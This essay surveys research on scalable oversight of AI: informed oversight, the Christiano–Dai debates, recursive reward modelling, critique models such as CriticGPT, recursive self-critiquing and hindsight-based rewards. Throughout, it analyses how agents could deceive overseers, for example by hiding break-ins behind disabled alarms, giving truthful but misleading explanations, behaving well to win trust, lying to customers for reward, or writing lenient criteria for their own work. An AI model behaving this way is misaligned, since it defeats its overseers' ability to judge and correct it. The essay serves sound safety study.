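An owner who rewards the appearance of safety rewards Q most, although Q lets in eight times as many intruders as P. If she rewards only what she can foresee, she gets R and has 150 more break-ins than with P. If she knew about every break-in, she would choose P, since Q would then score only 60%.

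The formula also shows which changes further training would reward in each defender. If Q stops one more attack in every hundred, its score rises by only 0.1 percentage points, because it would have hidden nine out of ten of those break-ins anyway. If it hides one percentage point more of its break-ins, its score rises by 0.4 points, four times as much. P gains more from better defence, since stopping one more attack in every hundred raises its score by 1 point, while hiding one percentage point more of its break-ins raises it by only 0.05. An agent that starts out honest and competent therefore gains little from small steps towards deception, but training that explores very different behaviours may still arrive at Q.

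The owner can reduce the danger with an audit. If she uncovers a share $d$ of the hidden break-ins, Q's score falls to $0.96 - 0.36d$, so finding 3% of them is enough to put P ahead. But further training would favour defenders that hide more break-ins. If a defender stops 60% of attacks and hides all the rest, she has to find more than 12.5% of the hidden break-ins to put P ahead.

Even if the overseer suspects that a quiet day was faked, she must reward it as she would a real one, because the two look identical to her. The evaluator who sees only a clean log in Lang and colleagues' study of partly observed outcomes has the same problem.

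Dai asked why an agent would deliberately cause trouble, and how it would come to understand more than its overseer. Christiano replied that training makes the agent very good at reasoning about the world because such reasoning helps it find good actions. The agent then uses this ability to get whatever the overseer rewards, which doesn't require any ill will towards her.

An agent may exploit a flaw in the overseer's evaluation without planning to. Dai described an agent that is thinking about some unrelated topic when its line of thought happens to trigger such a flaw and receives a very high reward, so training strengthens that line of thought. Christiano had hoped that an overseer who was smarter than the agent and could watch it think would notice it preparing an attack, but in Dai's example the agent has no thoughts about an attack for the overseer to find.

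### Knowing everything the agent knows

Christiano's own answer is informed oversight, in which the overseer should be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. She could then reward X without understanding the world better than the agent does, and Q would get no reward for hiding break-ins.

To state the problem exactly, let $V(a)$ be how good action $a$ really is. Write $I_A$ for what the agent knows when it acts and $I_O$ for what the overseer knows when she judges. The symbol $E[V(a) \mid I]$ stands for the value that someone with information $I$ expects. The overseer's reward is her best estimate:

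$$R(a) = E[V(a) \mid I_O]$$

The agent picks the action for which it expects the highest reward. Informed oversight requires that, for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$E[R(a) \mid I_A] > E[R(b) \mid I_A] \;\Rightarrow\; E[V(a) \mid I_A] > E[V(b) \mid I_A]$$

In words, whenever the agent expects more reward from one action than from another, that action must also be better as far as the agent can tell. Christiano gives nearly the same condition in his essay. If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one the overseer would prefer.

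The condition holds if the overseer knows everything the agent knows and both reason correctly from the same starting assumptions. A standard result, the law of total expectation, then gives

$$E[R(a) \mid I_A] = E\big[\,E[V(a) \mid I_O] \,\big|\, I_A\big] = E[V(a) \mid I_A]$$

The overseer can still be wrong about an action, but the agent can't predict the direction of her mistake, because she has already used any knowledge that would let it do so. The equation fails for defender Q, because Q knows that it has switched off the alarm and the owner doesn't.

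The overseer doesn't have to understand every internal step of the agent's reasoning. Christiano gave the example of linear regression, a method that fits a straight line to data. It probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand. Dai asked whether informed oversight of more complicated models would amount to reverse engineering them. If so, he reasoned, an overseer who understood everything would in effect be programming the agent by hand, through many small adjustments. Machine learning is attractive largely because it spares people this work.

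Nobody knows how to guarantee that an overseer has access to everything the agent has learned. Christiano gave the example of an agent that should paint original pictures. The overseer can't tell from a painting alone whether the agent copied it. If the agent looks up other artists' work while it paints, she can check which pictures it opened. But if it memorised a picture during training, the memory is spread across its parameters and leaves no such record.

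In setting out the general problem of designing rewards, Christiano assumes that the overseer can consult, as often as she likes, a helper who is smarter than the agent. This assumption isn't enough, because a smarter person can still lack a particular fact. A senior detective may reason better than a junior colleague but not know that the back door was open, because only the colleague visited the crime scene.

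Thorough oversight is also expensive, and Dai asked how a developer could afford it when rivals used rewards that cost less to produce. Christiano replied that an overseer who costs ten times as much to run as the agent is affordable if she judges fewer than one in ten of its actions. The agent then has to learn from a small number of judgements, and another commenter pointed out that these may not contain enough information to identify what the overseer wants.

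### Dai's alternatives

Dai proposed several ways to do without informed oversight. One was to accept a less capable agent for now. The overseer gives X a low rating because she can't see why it works, and the agent remains no better than she is. Iterated amplification then extends her foresight, and she may approve X a few rounds later.

Christiano thought the delay might last too long. If the reasons behind X are complicated, the overseer may not understand them until the agent is much more capable. By then, there will be a more sophisticated action, Y, that works for reasons only a still more capable agent could grasp. The overseer keeps improving but never catches up with what a rival could do by rewarding results. How much this matters depends on the length of the lag, since a developer could probably tolerate being one round of training behind but might well be ruined by being five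 years behind.

Dai also suggested that the agent explain each action to give the overseer a hint. Christiano didn't think that rewarding an agent for convincing the overseer would clearly encourage the right behaviour. Another commenter gave the example of an agent that searches all possible plans for one that serves a harmful goal, looks good to the overseer and comes with an ordinary explanation. Defender Q could truthfully explain that it had moved the security logs to a better protected server, without mentioning that the alarms no longer read them.

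Dai replied that training should remove such an agent. A slightly different agent that cared a little more about looking good and a little less about the harmful goal would find plans that the overseer liked better. Training would favour that agent, then one that cared even less about the harmful goal, and so on until the goal disappeared. The commenter agreed that this would work in theory but said that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best possible agent. Dai worried instead that an agent trained hard enough to look good would eventually find flaws in the overseer's judgement, whatever its original goal.

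The commenter compared the danger to that of lobbyists misleading politicians and spies misleading counterintelligence officers. Dai pointed out that a lobbyist knows details the politician doesn't and has more time to think about the issue. An overseer in iterated amplification, however, is supposed to see whatever the agent sees and to have more computing power. The commenter accepted that the comparison was imperfect and was unsure what would happen when the overseer was the stronger party.

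Dai suggested that the overseer's real disadvantage may be memory. The agent has learned something from every example in its training, whereas she starts each judgement afresh. She could be given the same training data, and Christiano agreed that this was a reason to think informed oversight might be possible. But nothing ensures that she would use the data as well as the agent does. A million network logs may contain a pattern that no single log reveals. The agent can learn it gradually during training, while a person could read logs for years without seeing it.

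Dai asked why anyone should use reinforcement learning here at all. People normally prefer it to imitation when nobody can demonstrate the task, when demonstrating it takes more effort than evaluating it, or when the agent should outperform the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply if the overseer and her helpers were already more capable than the agent. An agent that copied them would also have no reason to search for actions that merely looked good. One commenter replied that finding an action the overseer approves of may take much less computation than copying how she would find it. Christiano agreed and didn't see how a developer could compete by imitation alone, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. He also thought that a developer who relied on imitation would still need informed oversight to check the trained agent, but not to set its reward.

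### Relying on what has worked before

During the exchange, Christiano made a concession that weakens the case for foresight. An overseer sometimes expects an action to have good consequences because similar actions have had them in the past, and Christiano considered this kind of reasoning too important to leave out. But an overseer who uses it can reward misleading appearances even if she never waits for the results of the action she is judging.

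Suppose the network's owner gives her reward before each measure takes effect, based only on what she expects. She bases her expectations on the past year's records, in which networks with measures like P's looked safe after 95% of attacks and networks with measures like Q's looked safe after 96%. She therefore expects slightly more from Q and rewards it accordingly. Her judgement is foresight, but the records behind it contain the same hidden break-ins as before.

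The overseer could refuse to rely on any record that she can't explain. That would protect her from Q, but it would also have ruled out using aspirin before 1971, when researchers discovered how it works. Christiano concluded that an overseer must either accept the risk of using such evidence or ignore it and fall behind.

Dai replied that people run this risk without any AI. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many measures and happen on one that makes the detector report "no attack" during an attack. She would conclude that the measure worked and use it more often. Dai thought this conflicted with Christiano's earlier claim that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why they work.

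Both points can be true, because the danger grows with the number of measures tried. If one measure in a million blinds the detector, a person who tries ten has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one that does, while an agent that tries ten million should expect to find about ten. These numbers are invented and assume that each attempt is independent, but they show why the same habit of mind can be reasonable in a person and dangerous as a training signal.

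### New ideas and long-term strategies

Evan Hubinger, who also took part in the 2019 exchange, applied similar considerations to recursive reward modelling in his 2020 overview of 11 proposals. An agent trained by this method can use ideas that no human would produce, and it can learn long-term strategies. Hubinger thinks both abilities make the agent more useful but also more dangerous.

His comments in the exchange help to explain why. He wrote that many natural attacks on an overseer exploit something the model knows and the overseer doesn't. The overseer has a better chance of recognising what an agent is doing if it is restricted to ideas that people might have had. Hubinger also hoped to prevent some attacks by keeping the model "myopic", meaning that it doesn't consider plans whose benefits come later. An agent that has learned to sacrifice a piece in a game to win later could behave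 well for a while to gain the overseer's trust. Reinforcement learning over many steps teaches the general skill, and the user can't easily confine it to games.

Hubinger was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. He preferred imitative amplification, with oversight as a separate check on the agent's inner workings. The developers save a series of versions of the model during training. Suppose an attack needs at least $r$ training steps to develop. Many copies of an earlier version known to be sound work together to inspect the next $r - 1$ versions for signs of an attack. If they find any, the developers return to a version from before the attack began and train again in a way that avoids it.

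Dai asked how the inspectors could be sure of catching every kind of attack without raising so many false alarms that the method became useless. Hubinger said this was the hard part and still an open question. His scheme also requires training to change the model slowly and smoothly, so that some earlier version can always understand the current one. Hubinger would have been fairly surprised if future methods broke this assumption. Dai was less sure, because people sometimes make sudden leaps when they improve something. A training algorithm might also learn to recognise where a series of small changes was heading and go there directly.

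### Giving the overseer what the learner has learned

In 2020 Christiano returned to the gap between agent and overseer in an essay on what he called inaccessible information, which a model may have but its developers can't get it to report reliably. Developers can reward correct answers to the questions they are able to check, and hope that the model will answer the others honestly too.

The hope may fail because two ways of answering fit the same training data. Suppose the network's owner trains the defender to answer whether anyone has read her files, using a thousand cases that experts have investigated fully and judged correctly. A model that reports what happened gets every case right, but so does one that reports what an expert would conclude from the evidence. Their answers differ only when the evidence is misleading, and the training data contains no such cases.

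Dai had raised a version of this problem with Christiano before. He imagined a process that produces true statements only when the overseer can check them, and worried that the overseer might have to consider this almost 50% likely. Christiano asked where the figure came from. He also thought that such a process would probably not be catastrophic unless it began choosing its statements to push events in a harmful direction.

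A commenter on the original essay suggested studying which habit a model learns by training it on a child's answers, then checking whether it gives any weight to an adult's answers on questions where the child and adult disagree. Researchers have since run similar experiments in which a small AI model takes the child's place and supervises a more knowledgeable model.

In 2021 Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, built on an idea of Christiano's to describe a more direct approach called "imitative generalization". Developers search for notes that would enable a person to give the answers, instead of training a model to give them. Suppose they want to label photographs of dogs by breed, and every husky in their labelled photographs is standing on snow. An ordinary model may learn that snow means husky and then fail on huskies photographed indoors. A person who read the note "a husky is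 any dog on snow" would find it implausible and could reject it.

The search combines this sense of plausibility with how well the notes work. Let $x_i$ be a photograph and $y_i$ its correct label. The best notes, $z^*$, are those with the highest total:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how likely a person considers the notes before she sees any labels, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability she gives to the correct label when she uses them. She then labels new photographs using the best notes, and a model learns to imitate her.

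Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs. With the note about snow, the person gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, but she thinks the note has only one chance in 1,000 of being true. Its total is about −1.0 − 6.9 = −7.9. With a note that huskies look like wolves, she gives each correct label a probability of 0.96, and the note has one chance in ten of being true. Its total is about −4.1 − 2.3 = −6.4, which is higher than the snow note's. With 1,000 photographs from the same source, the totals become about −17 for snow and −43 for wolves, so the snow note now has the higher total. The person's common sense therefore protects her only when the misleading notes fit the data at most slightly better than the good ones.

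In the network example, the owner could read in the notes what the defender has learned about intruders. She could then see why P's unusual measures work and reward them without relying on appearances. But the notes for a modern AI system might be far too long for anyone to read, in which case she would need assistants to consult them for her. The notes would also have to express everything useful that the system has learned, including patterns for which people have no words. If they left something out, a model trained directly on the data would perform better, and the owner would again have to choose between accepting worse performance and trusting what she can't see.

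Some researchers would accept a small loss in performance to avoid rewarding plans that the overseer doesn't understand. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described a training method that doesn't pass future rewards back to the agent's current action. The agent therefore gains nothing now by preparing to collect a high reward later, for example by tampering with its own reward signal. If the overseer doesn't understand how such a plan works, training by default gives the agent no incentive to follow it. Lindner acknowledged that the agent may still use bad means to win approval within a single step. The method also excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, so the agent would play move 37 only if its overseer already thought it was a good move. The method's designers consider this a worthwhile trade for sufficiently superhuman systems.

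## Book summaries and written critiques: the first working versions

In 2019, few tasks were suitable for testing recursive reward modelling. By 2021, language models summarised text well enough that summarising whole novels had become a suitable test. A person needs more than 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to summarise it, so collecting thousands of judgements from people who have read the book would be very expensive.

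### Summarising a novel in layers

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found a way to spare human evaluators most of the reading. They worked at OpenAI in a team managed by Leike and Christiano. A short program cut each novel into pieces of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a page or two, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each piece. The program then joined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries for the model to summarise, and repeated this step until one short text covered the whole book. An average novel had about 200 pieces at the bottom level, about 20 summaries at the next and usually two more levels above. To help the model follow the plot, the program also gave it as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

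A single model wrote the summaries at every level. Paid labellers first wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. As in ordinary RLHF, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the policy. Each summary was a separate task, so the reward for one never depended on the summaries made from it later. Training began with the opening pages of books and moved up the tree, because upper-level summaries are useless until the lower-level ones make sense. Summarising an entire book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

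To test the result, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary of it and rated the other summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. On average its summaries were much worse than the labellers' own, and they often read like lists of events. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election as president in 2008, while the best human one first covers his youth, his marriage and his years in the Senate.

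Ratings for whole books were clearly lower than ratings for any of the smaller tasks, because errors from every level end up in the final text. If each round of summarising had a 90% chance of keeping an important event, to use an invented figure, the event would survive four rounds only 66% of the time. Higher-level summaries can also repeat false statements from lower ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks a character for their hand. The model had only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance.

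The training did little to stop such an error from passing into higher-level summaries. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, which at the upper levels consisted of other summaries. A summary that faithfully repeated the false proposal could therefore receive the highest rating. Some important things never reached the upper levels, such as a resentment that builds through many details too small for a chapter summary.

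More training on the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the first group of pieces and the summary that joined them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the poor quality of the summaries passed to the upper levels, since labellers agreed with one another less when those summaries were incoherent, but they could not rule out a bug in their code.

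*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes its method as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones. But the model also reads only the lower summaries when it writes a higher one, so the method splits up the task itself, whereas the 2018 proposal splits up only the evaluation. If only the judge read the lower summaries, one that mistook the dance for a proposal might still mislead her, but it would not prevent the model from getting the scene right.

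Wu and colleagues would have preferred a version in which the labeller judges a summary against the whole stretch of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as help and returning to the original text when those summaries seem contradictory. They settled on a simpler version partly because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

### Assistants that point out flaws

A year later, another OpenAI team that included Leike built an assistant solely to help with evaluation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques, short comments that each identify a flaw in an answer. The answers were summaries of one aspect of a passage. One example is a story about a quiet, helpful king, which is set in a medieval kingdom according to the answer but in a video game according to the critique. A reader might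 easily miss this, but after reading the critique she only has to find the line in which the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person doing their best, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers working alone, and their average rating for these summaries was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, although they found more serious ones too.

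These figures alone don't prove that the critiques made anyone's judgement more accurate, because people who see eight complaints about a summary may just believe them. The hidden flaws provide a better test, since the person who planted each one knew what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who planted the flaws also checked the labellers' other criticisms, and accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without. So the assistant helped labellers find more real flaws and barely changed the share of invalid criticisms. Even with help, labellers missed the planted flaw more than half the time, in a task that takes a person ten minutes at most.

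A critic is of little use to an evaluator if it can detect a flaw but doesn't mention it. Saunders and colleagues measured this shortfall by having a model write two summaries and choosing between them in two ways:

- The model gave each summary a probability of containing a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower probability.
- The model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious and valid the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder one.

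Choosing by probability yielded better summaries than choosing by critique, so the probabilities reflected something that the critiques left out. Larger models showed no sign of closing this gap, although they wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. Among the artificial tasks, the gap also appeared for logic puzzles, but critiques did better than probabilities on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text.

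The gap is an obstacle to informed oversight, but it may overstate how many specific flaws the model detects but doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and rate a summary lower because that labeller's summaries tend to have flaws, without having found a particular flaw to report.

### Planted bugs and invented bugs

The hidden flaws also gave researchers a way to test assistants on real tasks. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) called this the one idea he wanted his audience to remember, and credited it to William Saunders. A test of assistance needs tasks that people can't judge alone, but nobody has correct judgements of those tasks to score evaluators against. The solution is to take a real answer, damage it, and show evaluators either the original or the damaged version. Some evaluators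 work alone and others with an assistant, and the researchers count how often each group finds the damage. A listener objected that evaluators might learn to recognise signs of tampering in general instead of actual faults. Leike agreed this could be a problem but did not know how serious it would be in practice.

OpenAI then used planted flaws on a large scale, both to train the critic and to test it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing a colleague's work, and were supposed to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT,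 a model from the GPT-4 family. Critics trained without planted bugs were much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agree less about which critique is better when they don't already know what is wrong.

In blind comparisons, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Their critiques were preferred less often mostly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they did not know the software library.

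Developers most want to catch the natural bugs that everybody missed, and neither set represents these well. The planted bugs differ from the mistakes that models make and resemble the critic's training data. The natural bugs were in the test because a person had already noticed them, so they tend to be easy for people to find.

In a further test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% includes only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, the critiques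 helped people find many errors that the first labellers had missed.

It also invented bugs. Critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but contained more imaginary ones and more quibbles. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and keeping the one with the highest total:

$$\text{total} = r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $\lambda$ is a number the researchers choose. Suppose a critique with three comments has a score of 1.2 and one with six comments has a score of 0.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.5 against 1.2. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, with 2.4 against 2.1. The researchers did not know which value of $\lambda$ would be best for professional raters, since an evaluator who believes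 an invented bug will rate good code too low.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote far more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and quibbles than the model's critiques. But these teams of contractor and model were no more thorough than the model by itself. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they had a good chance of missing any bug that the model missed.

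McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the critic-assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, because the comparison was too expensive. They assumed it would, but noted that a critic can remove some human biases from the ratings and introduce consistent biases of its own, which the coding model would then learn to exploit. They called critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and did not know when it would make sense to take another.

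### Critiques of critiques

In his 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks by how much help a person needs to judge them. She can judge level-one tasks alone. For level two, she needs an assistant whose work she can judge alone, such as a critic that points to a bug she can confirm. A large program may contain a bug that only a complicated test reveals, and the test may have mistakes she can't find. She then needs another assistant to check the test, which puts the program at level three.

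Leike wanted machines to do all the intellectual work of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on saying what they want. The main obstacle is that, from level three on, the evaluator relies on assistants whose work she can't check directly. She also has to know which level a task is on. Leike worried that a model could become better at telling this than its evaluators. It might then recognise a level-four task in training meant for level three and do anything at all on it. He did not know how to prevent this. Saunders and colleagues add that some questions may never reduce to questions a person can judge without help. Judging an answer about climate change may require answering questions about economics, and these may depend on predictions about climate change.

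Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether further levels help. They proposed that it is easier to judge a critique than to write one, easier still to judge a critique of a critique, and so on. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. On the first level, a participant read two other people's solutions and gave what she thought was the right answer. On the second, she also read two first-level critiques, and on the third, two second-level ones. In another experiment, language models with 7 or 72 billion parameters wrote everything that the participants read. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family and are weak by the standards of 2026. These are the percentages of questions that people answered correctly:

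| Questions and who wrote the material | Alone | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English test, people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| School mathematics, people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Harder English test, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

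The gains in the first two rows came with more labour at each level. A second-level answer draws on two solutions and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five people working alone. Wen and colleagues therefore compared second-level answers with a majority vote that took the same effort. Across five kinds of question, second-level answers beat individual answers by 12 to 24 percentage points, but they beat the vote by only 2 to 9.

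Comparing second-level answers with a vote among first-level critics tests whether judging critiques has an advantage over writing them. The second level led by 4 points on school mathematics and by less than 3 points on the other four kinds of question, including Chinese reading, where it had no lead. Each set contained 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points. The third level did somewhat better on the two tests that included it, beating a vote among second-level critics by about 3 and 4 points.

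When models wrote the material, the first two levels still helped people a lot, but the third was worse than the second in all three rows. The drops were only one, three and two questions, too few to show that a third level does harm, but they don't support the idea that each level makes the job easier. Wen and colleagues also had models judge one another's critiques, and report that the models had notable difficulty with the higher levels. All these questions had a known correct answer and a short list of options, so the task was much simpler than judging a novel or a chip.

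### Criteria checked against verified outcomes

Further levels of criticism add no information about what happened when somebody carried out the work. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* describes a system, SERA, that takes this information from outside. Before an agent hands a subtask to a copy of itself, it writes a few weighted criteria for success, which it can't change afterwards to suit the result. When the copy finishes, the same model scores the copy's work by these criteria, and the score becomes the copy's reward.

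A model that sets its own examination has an obvious way to raise its marks. If developers rewarded the criteria whenever the overall task went well, the model could learn to write lenient criteria and do work that satisfies them, and scores would rise without any improvement in the work. SERA's developers instead have the system attempt the same subtask several times, obtain an independent verdict on each attempt, and train the model to write criteria that rank successes above failures. For a success with score $s_i$ and a failure with score $s_j$, the penalty is

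$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

where $\delta$ is the lead that a success ought to have. If $\delta$ is 0.2, a success at 0.7 and a failure at 0.6 give a penalty of 0.1. If the scores are the other way round, the penalty is 0.3. Only a lead of at least 0.2 avoids it altogether.

On a set of text-based games in which several agents have to coordinate, SERA completed 65% of tasks, compared with 52% for an earlier method that gave each subtask a simple pass or fail. When the model used its own criteria without being trained to write them, it completed 51%, no better than the earlier method. Training it to write them added about 9 points. Another version added a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely, whether or not the high scores went to successful attempts. This cut the success rate from 75% to 66% on a different benchmark, about crafting objects from recipes.

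SERA still needed outside verdicts, though far fewer than the earlier method (about 36,000 instead of 148,000 on the games). A program supplied the verdicts for the recipes. Another language model supplied them for the games, so there only the result of the whole task had a fully objective check. The experiments tested one small model on two artificial benchmarks.

### Judging research

Writing a research paper was one of the main examples in the 2018 proposal, and research was central to Leike's later defence of the method. Some problems in AI alignment may have no solution simple enough for people to find in time, so he wanted to train AI systems to look for solutions. He argued that people could supervise this work because alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If an assistant pointed out flaws, they could recognise any research that had no flaw they could confirm. Leike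 gave everyday examples of evaluation being easier than production, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in and shoppers who can choose a phone they couldn't build. He accepted that there are exceptions, for instance in cryptography, and doubted that anyone has a good way to evaluate economic policy.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some of the first direct evidence on whether research is one of the exceptions. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when a model trained on tables of data has been given an unfamiliar kind of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and graphics processors for experiments.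 People who had worked on the original papers judged the results.

The judges rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, but they abandoned their best ideas after small tests and drew sweeping conclusions from the failures. Viet Nguyen, who judged the paper on tables, called one such conclusion "a huge leap". A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

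The reviews that the agents collected while drafting are more informative about evaluation than the two verdicts. Each agent could send its draft to another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The copy never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the faults that the human judges later found. The model could therefore identify many of a paper's faults even though it could not write a good paper itself, as one would expect if evaluating is easier than producing.

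But the list was not enough to improve the papers. The reviews mentioned fatal problems, such as hand-picked data, among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike, mostly by adding caveats. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A human evaluator who relied on such reviews would have to decide which faults are fatal and which reviewer to believe, and that requires some of the expertise the assistant was supposed to replace.

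Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. The test would also need good papers, as well as bad papers that look good. The faults in these two were plain to an expert, but models can learn to produce work that misleads human judges.

The human judges had spent months on the same questions, so they were better informed than most evaluators can hope to be. Kirgis and colleagues chose them because ordinary peer review is so unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. This weakens the 2018 paper's argument from peer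 review, because reviewing takes much less work than research partly because reviewers do it badly. Rejecting these two papers surely didn't require months of preparation, and both also exceeded the conference's page limit. The judges may also have been biased, since they had already found their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers.

Evaluation takes the least effort in the parts of mathematics where researchers write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can check every step, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended and decide whether the theorem was worth proving. When a proof is in ordinary prose, the evaluator has to follow the argument herself or trust a critic to find any gaps.

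## Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation: judging after the consequences are shown

A program can check a formal proof, but not whether a customer will be glad she followed a chatbot's advice. Even if a critic points out doubtful claims in the advice, the customer still has to guess how things will turn out. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows evaluators the consequences, or a model's simulation of them, before asking for a rating. They first posted their paper in January 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2026.

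### Why forecasts reward persuasion

Liang and colleagues mainly studied a chatbot that helps people shop. Each customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. The researchers scored each outcome by what they call true utility:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A product without the required feature scores −1.
- A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

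Suppose none of the shop's televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot tells the customer so, and she leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest television has 8K. If she believes this with probability $p$, she expects a utility of $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1)$, or $2p - 1$. At 90% confidence, that is 0.8. A chatbot rewarded for her expected utility therefore gets more reward by lying, and the reward increases with how convincing the lie is. Once she has bought the television and discovered its resolution, her utility is −1 however confident she was.

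To state the difference in general, let $s$ be the relevant facts, such as each television's features, and $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Write $U(s,z)$ for the utility that will result on average if the facts are $s$, given what she decides to do. The two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim w}[U(s,z)]$$

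The foresight value uses the customer's beliefs about the facts, $b$, which depend on what the chatbot tells her, whereas the hindsight value uses a simulator's beliefs, $w$, which should not depend on what the chatbot tells her. Her state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what she buys. Under hindsight, the chatbot can still earn reward by changing her decision, but not by changing what she expects to get.

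### What the theorem covers

An evaluator can only look at consequences up to some point, after $N$ steps. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on the error this causes. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value between two courses of events, and $\beta$ a number that is higher the more reliably the evaluator picks the better one. The probability that she prefers one of them then lies between $\sigma(\beta(\Delta - \varepsilon))$ and $\sigma(\beta(\Delta + \varepsilon))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in ordinary reward modelling and

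$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible per step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes each step count for less than the one before. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows, a large enough $N$ brings her choices arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees the entire future. The theorem assumes that she chooses by the logistic formula, that rewards are bounded, and that both courses of events start from the same information.

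How long she has to wait depends heavily on how much she cares about the future. Suppose each step is a day and daily rewards range from −1 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, 50 days of hindsight bring $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, but with 0.99 she needs more than two years.

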